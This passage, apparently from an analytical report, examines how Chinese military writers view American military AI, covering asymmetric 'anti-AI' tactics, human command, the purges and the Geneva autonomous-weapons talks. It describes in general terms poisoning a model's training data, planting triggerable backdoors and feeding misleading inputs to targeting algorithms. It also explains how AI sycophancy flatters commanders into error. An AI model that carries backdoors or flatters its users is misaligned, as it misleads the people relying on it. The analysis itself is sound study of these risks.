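Many of these projects resemble American ones. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul found requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones, much like the Pentagon's Replicator programme, and others "strikingly similar" to the Pentagon's plan for joint all-domain command and control. SOFREP's *Army Identifies China’s Emerging Precision Attack Strategy* calls the PLA's concept of multi-domain precision warfare "somewhat of a copycat effort" based on the same plan, but says it uses AI more aggressively for long-range attack.

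The objection to copying American software is that it was designed for an army organised like the American one. A system like Maven gives staff officers several options within minutes, but this saves time only if one of those officers is allowed to choose. Under the PLA's centralised command, officers may get the options in minutes and then wait hours for approval. Senior commanders could also use the detailed picture on their screens to direct small units themselves, which would overload the commanders and make their headquarters an even better target.

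The purges make this worse. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones. An acting commander who fears for his post has good reason not to overrule a computer and not to act until a superior agrees. Bresnick and his colleagues worry that leaders who rely on AI instead of their officers could misread an opponent's military or diplomatic signals.

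Some PLA writers reject imitation. In March 2023 a PLA Daily essay on people's war, Mao Zedong's approach of mobilising the population against a stronger enemy, warned against the "trap" of fighting the same way as the opponent. *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025) traces the PLA's ambition to "design" future war to commentaries such as a 2016 piece by Jia Daojin of the Academy of Military Sciences, who argued that first-class militaries design wars. These are statements of intent, but the PLA's procurement requests show that it often wants American capabilities anyway. An earlier CSET study described the United States as both the PLA's "strong enemy" and its role model.

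Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei make a more practical proposal in their work on the Iran war, where they recommend distributed command with backup decision-making centres, according to Breaking Defense. Chinese technical studies have also examined how local command posts could keep working after they lose contact with headquarters. This would help the PLA survive an attack on its networks, but it wouldn't necessarily give junior officers more freedom, because a backup post could simply keep following headquarters' plan. The "grab" mode in the order-dispatch research comes closer to giving them that freedom, since it lets units claim targets for themselves, but so far it is part of a simulation.

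Central control might help during development. A single authority can order every service to use the same data format, and it can concentrate money on a few projects, as Zhu recommends. The Pentagon, by contrast, has struggled for years to make its services share data. But an army that builds a common system by command still has to let people use it quickly in a war. PLA Daily's writers can blame slow decisions on old habits, poor data or weak training, but they can hardly blame centralised control, because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

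## What asymmetric answers to American military AI do they propose?

An asymmetric answer attacks or avoids an opponent's strength without trying to equal it. Speeding up China's own military AI takes years, and the PLA might have to fight sooner, so PLA authors also write about making American AI work badly. Lee describes Chinese efforts both to match American forces and to get around their advantages, and notes that Chinese thinkers expect AI to help with both.

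### War between systems

These proposals rest on a theory older than the PLA's interest in AI. PLA theorists see modern war as a contest between systems, each made up of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply units that depend on one another. A missile battery that has lost its link to a radar still has its missiles but can't aim them. An attacker who breaks the right links can therefore defeat a force without destroying most of it.

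Lee calls this the PLA's orthodox view of war and describes the aim as "cascading and compounding failure", in which each breakdown causes others. He cites a foreign assessment that Chinese authors are still trying to persuade the officer corps to accept what such a war requires, so the theory is probably better established in the journals than in the units.

A made-up example shows why links make attractive targets. Suppose a strike takes five successive steps, from detecting a ship to hitting it, and each step works 90 per cent of the time. The whole chain then works about 59 per cent of the time. If an opponent cuts one step to 50 per cent, the chain falls to about 33 per cent. But if the Americans have a second, independent way of doing the weakened step, also at 50 per cent, that step works 75 per cent of the time and the chain recovers to about 49 per cent. The Pentagon tried to provide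 such second routes through its work on mosaic warfare.

He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong applied the theory to command posts in PLA Daily on 28 July 2026. They argue that a command post matters because it moves information, makes decisions and issues orders, so an attack should stop those functions, whether or not it destroys the building. In their view, planners should judge an attack by how widely the failure spreads rather than by the physical damage. By that measure, a small, accurate weapon might achieve as much as a heavy one. They present this only as a concept, refer to the opponent only as an "enemy", and describe no weapon, exercise or test.

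AI gives an attacker more links to attack, because a targeting program needs data, an algorithm and computers to run on. It can also fail without anyone noticing. Unlike a crew with a dead radio, an officer whose software has mistaken a decoy for a launcher may not know there is a problem.

### The "anti-AI" coverage of May 2025

*How China's military might use anti-AI tactics* (Defense Priorities, 2025) reproduces comments that Lyle Goldstein gave the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, for a report published on 21 May 2025. Goldstein directs the Asia programme at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. He said the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics" during five years of wide discussion about AI on the battlefield. He was particularly interested in the PLA's combination of "hard and soft combat capabilities".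 He thought the war in Ukraine and Hellscape, the American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, had been "wake-up calls".

The Chinese article behind this coverage was most likely an instalment of "Intelligentized Warfare Panorama", a series in PLA Daily. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) dates the article to the same month and describes the same mixture of hard and soft methods. PLA Daily divided an enemy's military AI into three targets and recommended attacking them all at once:

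- Data. Disguise, false signals and corrupted examples would give the enemy's AI a wrong picture.
- Algorithms. Misleading inputs would exploit weak points in a model, so that it misjudges what it sees or wastes time on fruitless searches.
- Computing power. "Hard" attacks would destroy data centres and links or disable them through cyberattack. "Soft" attacks would flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and tie up the enemy's computers.

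Goldstein's remark about moving swiftly fairly describes the discussion, but it doesn't show how much has reached the troops. In an April 2026 commentary on the Iran war, reported by Liu, PLA Daily again called for "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's kill chains. The newspaper has now published the idea at least twice in a year, first as general theory and then as a lesson from an American war.

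### Deceiving sensors and algorithms

Of these methods, deception has come closest to practical use against AI. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force, which played the enemy, fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as artillery. Many of the targets were decoys, and firing at them revealed Blue's positions. Exercise control then announced that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

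The trick assumes that American forces let software recognise targets by their appearance, heat or radar signature and don't check the results carefully enough. Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin assumed something similar in PLA Daily when they listed poorer recognition of camouflaged targets among Maven's weaknesses. But the exercise proves little about Maven, because Blue was a Chinese unit using the PLA's own equipment.

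Decoys and camouflage are fielded capabilities. Chinese companies sell coverings that hide a vehicle from cameras, heat sensors and radar, and one advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. An advertisement doesn't prove that the PLA bought the product, and no public evidence shows any of these products fooling an American targeting system. The PLA also trains its own forces to recognize decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added false targets to its drills so that pilots had to sort them from real ones.

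Attacks on algorithms are still mostly a concept. PLA analysts want planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in ways the algorithms were not trained to handle. Planners would have trouble doing this because they don't have the classified American models.

He, Xu and Liu give the best reason to doubt that deception would work. They write that AI can detect disguise by comparing many kinds of evidence, including heat, radio emissions, terrain and the timing of messages. An inflatable vehicle that fools a camera would have much more trouble fooling such a system, and a decoy headquarters would have to imitate a real one's rhythm of decisions and pattern of traffic. Even a headquarters that stays silent for long periods becomes traceable when it communicates. He, Xu and Liu are describing what the PLA could do to an enemy, but American software could do the same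 to the PLA.

### Corrupting or starving data

An attacker can corrupt a model's training data before a war or mislead a working system during one. Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists "soft-kill" techniques including data pollution and backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger later.

Experiments outside China suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples can compromise even a large model, but getting them into the right training set is difficult. The American military now uses commercial models trained partly on public text, and some of the agents inside Maven analyse public sources of intelligence. Outsiders can reach that kind of data much more easily than radar recordings on a classified network. The proposal plausibly assumes that the Americans can't check everything their systems learn from. It is still at the stage of concept and research,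 and there is no public evidence that the PLA has corrupted an American military model.

A military can also weaken an opponent's AI by giving it less data to learn from. Yuan, Ye and Qin argue in PLA Daily that detailed data about an opponent comes only after fighting begins, which implies that concealment would work best at the start of a war. The PLA would have to transmit less and hide new equipment and tactics. Its own units would then share less data and get less realistic practice, though the writers who want faster progress say the units badly need both.

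### Attacking communications, satellites and computing centres

PLA Daily opened an article on 16 November 2026 with reports of Russian drones hunting Ukraine's terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. The drones found the terminals by their heat, and small attack drones and artillery then destroyed them. The example suggests that a force using commercial satellites, as American forces do, is only as secure as its ground equipment. But the newspaper added that Ukraine had kept its command links open through a ground network, which makes the case mixed evidence that such attacks work. The headline called for more resilient networks, and the article is mainly advice on protecting the PLA's own communications.

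Jamming is an established military capability, and Chinese researchers want AI to improve it. South China Morning Post's *‘New form of war’* (2026) describes a team that imagines a future "self-evolving" network, in which AI would learn from the radio environment, change how the network communicates and rearrange the PLA's whole electronic force without waiting for people. The same researchers wrote that the American military had already fitted early-warning aircraft, aircraft carriers, destroyers and frigates with devices that monitor the radio environment and routinely collect data on the ionosphere, the upper layer of the atmosphere that affects radio and satellite signals.

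Experts who spoke to Euronews could not tell how far China's military AI had really come, despite the country's public displays of drones and naval weapons (Desmarais, 2026).

Computing centres are the most ambitious target in PLA Daily's plan. They are large, fixed buildings that need a lot of electricity, and Iranian drones hit some in the Gulf in 2026. But many of the centres that American forces rely on are in the United States, so the PLA would have to attack American territory or break in through a network. Software running aboard a ship or an aircraft would also keep working after a distant computing centre shut down. No public source shows that the PLA has taken this idea beyond the concept stage.

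### Overwhelming costly platforms with cheap drones

This approach assumes that the United States has a few expensive ships and aircraft, and a limited stock of expensive missiles to defend them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship carries 60 interceptors costing $2 million each, and an attacker sends drones costing $50,000 each. If every interceptor destroys a drone, the defender spends $120 million to destroy $3 million of drones, and the ship has no interceptors left for the sixty-first. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei saw something similar in the Iran war, where cheap drones used up American interceptors.

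Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the National Defense University, wrote in Science and Technology Daily, a science ministry newspaper, that cheap drones would increasingly get through advanced defences. They cite a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a formation of a hundred drones. But they describe the contest as one of spear and shield, and expect lasers, microwave weapons and cheap AI-guided interceptors such as the American Merops to improve too. If they are right, drones may lose their cost advantage, because a laser shot costs very little.

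PLA authors were interested in drone strikes before the recent wars. A PLA Daily essay from July 2021 discussed the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones attacked Armenian air defences and ground forces. The essay said drones could strike the nodes of an enemy's system, an idea that connects them to the theory of war between systems. It also said that a defender has a wider choice of tools, both old and new. A PLA Daily article of 29 October 2026 went further, calling unmanned precision strikes the inevitable choice for fast, asymmetric combat between great powers. It said the PLA urgently needed to explore new ways of fighting suited to unmanned forces.

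The PLA has shown drone swarms in public, but not that it can use large numbers of drones against a fleet that is jamming them and shooting back. Range is also a limit, because a cheap drone can cross the Taiwan Strait but few could reach American bases on Guam.

Cheap drones also threaten the PLA. An invasion would put expensive Chinese ships in a narrow sea, which is why American commanders came up with Hellscape. Large numbers of drones may therefore help the strait's defenders more than they help China.

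### Working on commanders and publics

The remaining proposals would counter American technology by influencing the people who use it. Finding targets quickly is of little use if the government decides not to fight or a commander no longer trusts the software. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes PLA writers who extend the battlefield to the thinking of leaders and commanders.

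Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng treat war as partly a contest between ways of thinking. In their November essay, they mention that algorithms could search huge amounts of intercepted communications for an opposing commander's personal habits. A military that knew those habits could predict the commander's decisions and perhaps provoke bad ones. They assume a human weakness, which better American AI wouldn't remove. They give no example of anyone doing this.

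There is more evidence that the PLA is preparing to influence public opinion. It has requested software that makes fake images, video and audio, and Probasco and colleagues conclude from these requests that it appears ready to use such fakes more systematically. The requests show that the idea is more than theory, but not that the fakes would change anyone's mind. The implied American weakness is that an elected government needs public support, especially in a long war.

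In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, thinks Western analysts underrate this side of intelligentization. He compares advanced American weapons to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German tanks went around in 1940. He believes Beijing intends to use intelligentized warfare to gain control of Taiwan without a conventional war. His warning about Western analysts is reasonable, since most foreign studies concentrate on drones and targeting. But his claim about Beijing's intentions needs much stronger evidence than theory articles, and China has kept building a very large conventional force for use against Taiwan.

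Deception could also slow American commanders down, even if it didn't work every time. A commander who has twice fired on decoys may insist on checking every recommendation by hand, and so lose the speed that made the software valuable.

### Do Chinese authors see the objections?

American forces can harden their systems. Defense One lists two American research programmes, one on making AI resistant to misleading inputs and another on finding hidden backdoors. It calls them "building blocks" but warns that the United States could fall behind in deception, so the programmes don't show that Maven is well protected.

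Chinese authors accept that an opponent will adapt. He, Xu and Liu expect attacking and defending algorithms to learn from each other during a battle, so a trick that works once may soon fail. They want the PLA to test its algorithms constantly in simulated battles so that they stay ahead of those of potential opponents. They don't explain why the PLA would learn faster than the Americans, who have more recent combat data.

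Chinese authors are most candid about the danger that the same methods would work against the PLA. Sheng, Liang and Song wrote in PLA Daily in November that poisoned data could contaminate a model, cyberattacks could paralyse command links and misleading inputs could fool sensors. They warned that in a highly connected force, automated decisions could spread the failure of one node until the whole system collapsed. They recommend a mesh of connections instead of a single line, sensing and strike functions that many platforms can share, and software that isolates faults quickly. Zhang and Meng similarly expect drones, soldiers and lower command posts to keep a basic decision cycle going after an enemy hits a higher headquarters.

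These remedies weaken the case for He, Xu and Liu's plan to paralyse an enemy by attacking its command posts. If a well-designed Chinese force could survive such an attack, a well-designed American one could too. PLA Daily printed both arguments within four months, and none of these authors addresses the contradiction. The PLA may even be more vulnerable to such an attack than the American military, because its officers have less freedom to act when they lose contact with headquarters.

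Military journals in Taiwan and Australia have published proposals to use similar methods against China. Chang Chih-wei, writing in an academic journal of the Taiwanese navy, warns that AI in the PLA's war-gaming systems could reveal where Taiwan has hidden its forces. Chang wants Taiwan to respond with polluted data and tactical deception, the same methods PLA Daily recommends against an enemy's AI. An article in The Forge, a journal for Australian officers, uses an imagined war in 2035 to argue for combining methods against Chinese AI.

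Wang and colleagues found that some writers in the PLA's technical and military literature also fear "information cocoons", in which commanders see too narrow a range of information and make bad decisions. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned against depending too much on technology and proposed that instructors put deception into simulations, so that officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. Later commentary called for officers to explain each time why they had overruled the software. Such training is a sensible defence against the deception the PLA hopes to use on others, and American officers could train in the same way.

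Chinese authors recognise that military AI in general could cause escalation. A PLA Daily essay from May 2020 warned that AI would leave an opponent so little time to respond that the temptation to strike first would grow. It also noted that algorithms are fragile when someone feeds them bad data. Sheng, Liang and Song say autonomous weapons could increase misjudgements and damage strategic stability. But He, Xu and Liu recommend disabling command posts without discussing how the other side might react. A government that suddenly loses contact with its forces may assume that a much larger attack is coming, and it can't easily order those forces to stop shooting.

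### Do asymmetry and acceleration fit together?

PLA authors rarely present asymmetric methods as a cheap substitute for developing AI. Sheng, Liang and Song count drone swarms among the asymmetric threats that older forces can't handle, and they propose responding with more advanced AI, using "intelligence to defeat intelligence". Countering AI also requires AI, because engineers who want to fool a recognition program have to build good ones to test their ideas on. Drones, jammers and simulated opponents are useful both for developing AI and for countering it.

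Zhang Xicheng describes data as a new kind of ammunition, algorithms as the key to victory and data links as the battlefield's lifeline. These are close to the targets in PLA Daily's plan for attacking an enemy's AI. The PLA wants to build them for itself too, and as it builds more, an American attack could do more damage. It can't avoid this vulnerability by keeping its forces simple, because coordinated drones, jamming and long-range missiles all need a good network.

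The two approaches also compete for the same engineers and money. In a Taiwanese study from December 2024, Chai Wen-Chung and Hsieh Pei-Shiue judged that China couldn't overturn the American lead in the short term, but could partly make up for it by concentrating on certain kinds of combat or by combining existing equipment in new ways. An April 2026 report in Military Times likewise describes China as selective about its AI projects. One is an algorithm that covers blind spots in the air defences of the frigate Qinzhou, a modest improvement to a ship the navy already has.

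Which approach matters more may depend on how long a war lasts. Decoys and hidden tactics work best before the other side has seen them. Sheng, Liang and Song expect a long war to favour whichever force improves its systems faster, and to widen the gap between the strong and the weak. By their reasoning, deception and jamming could help the PLA through the opening weeks, but in a longer war it would need AI that learns at least as fast as the American systems.

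## Why do the same institutions call for limits on military AI?

PLA Daily tells officers to adopt AI faster but never to let a machine make the final decision. These aims are compatible, since a general may want software to propose strikes and a person to approve them. The defence ministry warns the world about unrestrained military AI, but it wants foreign governments, above all the American one, to accept restraints, whereas PLA Daily wants Chinese officers to keep thinking for themselves.

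### The "Terminator" statement

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the Iran war, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin answered a question for China's defence ministry. The questioner mentioned the use of AI in American operations against Venezuela and Iran, and the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, which had led to its break with Anthropic.

Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence decisions about war too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these practices would weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war, and could let the technology run out of control. He warned that the disaster in *The Terminator*, an American film about a military AI that turns on humanity, could then come true.

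He then said China's position was that humans must stay in charge of military AI, and that no country should use a lead in such technology to seek "absolute military hegemony" or harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. China wants governments to manage the risks through a process centred on the United Nations.

The defence ministry's account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, published the statement in Chinese and English. The English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" and translates "hegemony" as the milder "dominance". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) includes the added clause in its first sentence, so foreign readers got a firmer commitment than Chinese ones. The difference may be innocent, because a translator could have taken the clause from another official text.

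Jiang didn't define human control, mention any PLA system or propose a treaty. His phrase about territorial security also suits Beijing's position on Taiwan. China regards the island as its own territory, so in its view American help for Taiwan would violate Chinese sovereignty, but a Chinese attack on the island would not violate any country's sovereignty.

Jiang's answer repeated an established position, though a spokesman's answer ranks below a formal statement. In December 2021 Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, told a UN weapons conference that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". He asked great powers in particular to show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post. China had therefore settled on this language more than four years before the Iran war, and Jiang applied it to a new American campaign.

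### Why PLA Daily wants a commander to decide

PLA Daily argued for human command on professional grounds in an article on 31 December 2024, which The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* summarises. The article makes three main arguments, some stronger than others.

The best argument for limits is that a commander can reflect on what he did and take responsibility for it, while software can't. Even if a program chose targets better than any officer, the PLA would still need someone to explain a disaster, accept punishment and change the plan.

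Another argument is that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that people can't trace how a model reached its answer. PLA Daily wants a human to make the final decision as a safeguard against hidden errors. But an officer who can't see the model's reasoning can only compare its answer with his own judgement and other evidence. Opacity is therefore as much a reason to test models thoroughly as it is to have a human make the final decision.

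The argument that human commanders adapt better than AI is the weakest. PLA Daily wrote that commanders can respond to changing situations and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within set boundaries and often lacks originality. Yet PLA strategists admired AlphaGo in 2016 because it found tactics that no human had tried, and AI has become far more capable since then. If officers defend human command on the grounds of originality, their case will weaken each time a better model comes out.

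PLA Daily's preferred formula was that "humans plan and AI executes". This fits poorly with systems the PLA admires, such as Maven, which does much of the planning by proposing targets and plans for humans to choose from. Taken literally, the formula would also leave the attack itself to the machine, the step that most worries campaigners against autonomous weapons. However, PLA Daily called for human oversight of the execution and noted that even automated missile defences usually rely on a human for the final decision.

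How much that decision means depends on how long the human has to make it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, mentions an American goal of 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have 36 seconds. The PLA would face the same time limits if it reached that speed, and "the commander decides" could then mean approving nearly everything on the screen.

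### When the software agrees with the commander

Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that in June 2026 PLA Daily called it a "severe threat" when AI models tell users what they want to hear, even if this means endorsing obvious errors. This tendency makes human command a less reliable safeguard.

The newspaper blamed the way developers train models and the feedback people give the models. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones those people liked. People often like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

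Suppose a commander believes that an enemy will attack from the north and asks an AI system to assess the threat. Because the wording of his question reflects this belief, the system gives more weight to reports from the north, plays down the others and returns an assessment that supports him. He takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, even though the assessment only reflects his own opinion.

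PLA Daily described the same process in general terms, writing that a flattering model could reinforce prejudices, distort assessments and leave out alternatives to a choice the user had already made. It said the danger was growing as the military brings generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and war-gaming, and expected this to cause more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage.

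The usual argument for keeping a human commander in control assumes that he and the software make different errors, so each can catch the other's. Software that flatters the commander by agreeing with him repeats his mistakes, so giving him the final say doesn't correct them. It would help more to ask the software questions that don't reveal the preferred answer, or to have a separate team argue for a different one. A strict hierarchy makes both harder, since junior officers may already tell a superior what he wants to hear.

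This article is some of the best evidence that the PLA's concern about unreliable AI is real, because PLA Daily was warning its readers about systems their own forces are adopting and had little to gain abroad from doing so.

### Lim's count

Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, has measured how often PLA Daily makes the point about human command, because a single article can't show that the PLA has a settled view on it. Lim collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

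Lim searched the full text of each article, including the headline, for Chinese terms on these subjects, then identified themes from combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". No person or automated classifier sorted the articles individually.

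Between 2018 and 2025, the number of such articles rose from 45 to 153 a year, a factor of 3.4, while the number that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, a factor of 2.6.

Most of the increase in articles defending the commander's authority reflects the growth in PLA Daily's AI coverage. If the newspaper had defended that authority in the same proportion of its AI articles as in 2018, it would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025. Lim also found that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which by itself would raise the count from 45 to about 135. The newspaper now makes the point in a slightly larger share of its AI articles, but the main change is that it writes much more about AI. The repetition still matters, because the claim that humans must decide should have become rarer if the editors were preparing officers for machines that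 make decisions.

Lim acknowledges that the method has limits. It measures how often the newspaper uses certain language and can't replace a close reading of each article. A keyword search may count an article that merely describes an American rule about keeping humans "in the loop" and miss one that defends human command in unusual words.

Lim's most surprising finding is that PLA Daily articles defending human command discuss the battlefield and the chain of command more than 20 times as often as they discuss party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this, because the party and the officer corps aren't separate in China, and an argument in professional language can serve a political purpose. An officer who writes that only commanders can bear responsibility is also defending officers' standing, whether against algorithms or political interference.

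### Commanders Xi doesn't trust

PLA Daily insisted that experienced commanders are indispensable while Xi was removing them. The investigations of January 2026 left the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, without a chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Full generals led only two of the five theatre commands, the Eastern and the Central.

The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the removals continued in September, when the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party and the military, and that key posts are still vacant. Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) reports that Zhang Shengmin, the discipline officer who has led the purges, won a seat on the Politburo in November.

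Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the turn to AI. Xi removes commanders and hopes that machines can make up for what the PLA has lost. But the PLA's own newspaper says machines can't take over a commander's authority. Lim thinks that if Xi is substituting AI for weakened commanders, he is imposing a policy the PLA has never publicly accepted, which is one reason to doubt it will succeed.

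Lim also points out that Xi could fill the CMC's empty seats at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. Either Xi accepts the damage to readiness in exchange for loyalty, or he thinks the commission matters little because he and his personal staff hold the real authority. Zhang Shengmin's promotion is consistent with both explanations.

The argument is weakest on Xi's intention. The idea that AI is meant to compensate for poor officers comes from Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who rely on procurement requests from before Zhang and Liu fell from power. The United States has bought similar decision-support software without purging its high command on this scale, so the PLA would probably want it even without the purge. Lim also cites Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, who considers the disruption temporary. If Wuthnow is right, Xi may need new generals more than he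 needs AI to do their work. Wuthnow worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may lack the standing to challenge Xi's optimism about war.

### Unreliable machines or political control?

Fear of unreliable AI explains much of what Chinese officers and engineers write for one another. Bresnick reviewed articles for CSET in which Chinese defence experts were trying to solve the problems of untrustworthy AI and weak testing, so the experts had little reason to invent those problems.

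Concern about reliability is a reason to expect caution with immature AI, but much less reason to expect lasting restraint. An engineer who distrusts a targeting system wants to improve it, and if the tests go well, the objection disappears and the system enters service. The concern also doesn't explain the ministry's interest in the United Nations, since the PLA can test its own software without international agreement.

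Political control is another possible motive. The party's oldest rule about the military is that "the party commands the gun", and a program that decided when to shoot would not be subject to the party committees and discipline inspectors that oversee officers. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* cites the rule in describing research in Shijiazhuang, where an AI imitates a human commander's way of thinking. The researchers gave the AI supreme command in large computer war games because too few human commanders were available to take part, but it commanded no real forces.

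The same motive could also make party leaders want more AI, because a program can't take bribes, join a faction or plot against Xi. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal ones. Xi could use AI to take decisions away from his generals without breaking the principle that a human must decide, because the principle doesn't specify which human.

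Party control therefore explains why PLA writers would avoid proposing a machine with the final say, but it doesn't show how much the party wants to automate below that level. Lim's evidence also fits this explanation poorly, because PLA Daily nearly always gives operational reasons for limiting military AI. If political control were the main worry, PLA Daily could easily say so, since that is as safe an argument as any in a party newspaper.

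### Could limits hold back a stronger rival?

Jiang's statement is easier to explain as diplomacy. If the United States has better targeting software and more experience using it, an agreement that slowed both countries could hold the Americans back more, and China could narrow the gap without building anything. In that sense, arms control is another asymmetric answer to American AI, like decoys or jamming, except that it works in peacetime, by getting the other side to agree or by embarrassing it.

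Jiang's wording fits this explanation, because only a very strong military can realistically seek "absolute" hegemony and only a country that is ahead can misuse a lead. China's defence analysts mostly think the United States is ahead, so a rule against such behaviour would restrain Washington first and might not restrain the PLA for years. The timing also fits, because Jiang was answering a question about American conduct during an American war. Even without an agreement, his warning could appeal to governments that fear American power and to Americans who already opposed the Pentagon's demands.

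A government may truly fear losing control of AI and also see that limits would hurt its rival more. The weaker side in an arms race often has both reasons to support limits. But if China's only aim were to restrain the United States, it would want strict rules for AI-assisted targeting and command, where it thinks the Americans are strong, and loose rules for drone swarms, where it may be ahead. The UN talks on autonomous weapons offer a partial test, because they concern weapons that China is eager to build.

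### China's conduct in the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly inhumane arms. No treaty specifically bans or comprehensively regulates autonomous weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. An expert group spent 2025 and much of 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. In a 2025 working paper submitted to the CCW, China called its part in the group constructive and cited its position papers on military AI.

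China had stated its basic position in April 2018. It supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to:

- be lethal;
- operate without human intervention or control throughout its task;
- be impossible to stop once started;
- kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learn by itself in ways that go beyond human expectations.

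In 2022 China used the same five features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five, particularly because it could never switch the weapon off. The definition would exclude a drone that chose its own targets but had a working stop command. It would also exclude decision-support software, which doesn't carry out attacks itself.

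On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for talks on an agreement. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China was not among them, but the list doesn't show whether it voted in favour or abstained.

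The decision was due at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before the conference opened, Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A group of 50 states wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Moscow and Washington. A "protocol", which would have been binding, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the conference's last night, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of the proposal. By half past three,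 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the countries agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

China acted more favourably toward new rules than Russia or America did. Bot Mutiny, again relying on the Guardian, lists China among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. This is consistent with Jiang's statement and is some evidence against the idea that China wants limits only where the Americans are strong.

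China's support for a protocol doesn't count for very much, though. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. China could support a protocol without much risk of having to obey it, because Russia and the United States were almost certain to object. Løvold's account of the final days doesn't mention China, either as an obstacle or as a country that fought for stronger wording. China also wasn't among the seven countries that led the push for a one-year negotiation. If the talks did produce a ban, China's narrow definition would further limit what it had to give up.

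China has been less willing to sign some weaker documents. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" for responsible military AI. China attended but didn't endorse it. One reason may be that Beijing prefers the United Nations, where it has more influence, to forums that American allies organise. But if Beijing's main fear were out-of-control military AI, it would have had little to lose by endorsing a voluntary text.

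Direct talks with Washington have produced a little more. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a civilian institute, reported in June 2026 that Xi and President Trump had agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. American officials said the two leaders discussed human control of autonomous weapons the same week as the Geneva conference.

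Before the 2028 deadline, China may have to define human control in much more detail than Jiang did. Diplomats could ask whether a swarm is under human control if an operator launches 200 drones and the drones divide the targets among themselves. The PLA is already working on drones that divide tasks this way, so China's answer would affect its own forces as well as American ones.

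## How well do published writings show what the PLA believes and does?

Nearly all the evidence about how PLA officers see American AI comes from texts that the PLA let people read. Such a text proves that its author made an argument and that an editor allowed it. It is weaker evidence of what the author privately believes, and even weaker evidence of what the high command has decided or which equipment works.

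### Censors and secrets

China tightened its rules on military information online in March 2025. Hope, Forney and colleagues (2025) report that ten military and state bodies signed the rules, including the CMC department that handles propaganda and party loyalty. The rules list 11 kinds of approved content, starting with publicity for Xi's thinking. They ban 12 other kinds, including attacks on the party's absolute leadership of the armed forces. They also forbid disclosing military secrets, defence-industry secrets and unpublished information.

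Rules already required organisations to check for secrets before publishing. In December 2024 the Ministry of State Security complained that some had not checked strictly, and warned that foreign spies were collecting publicly available information.

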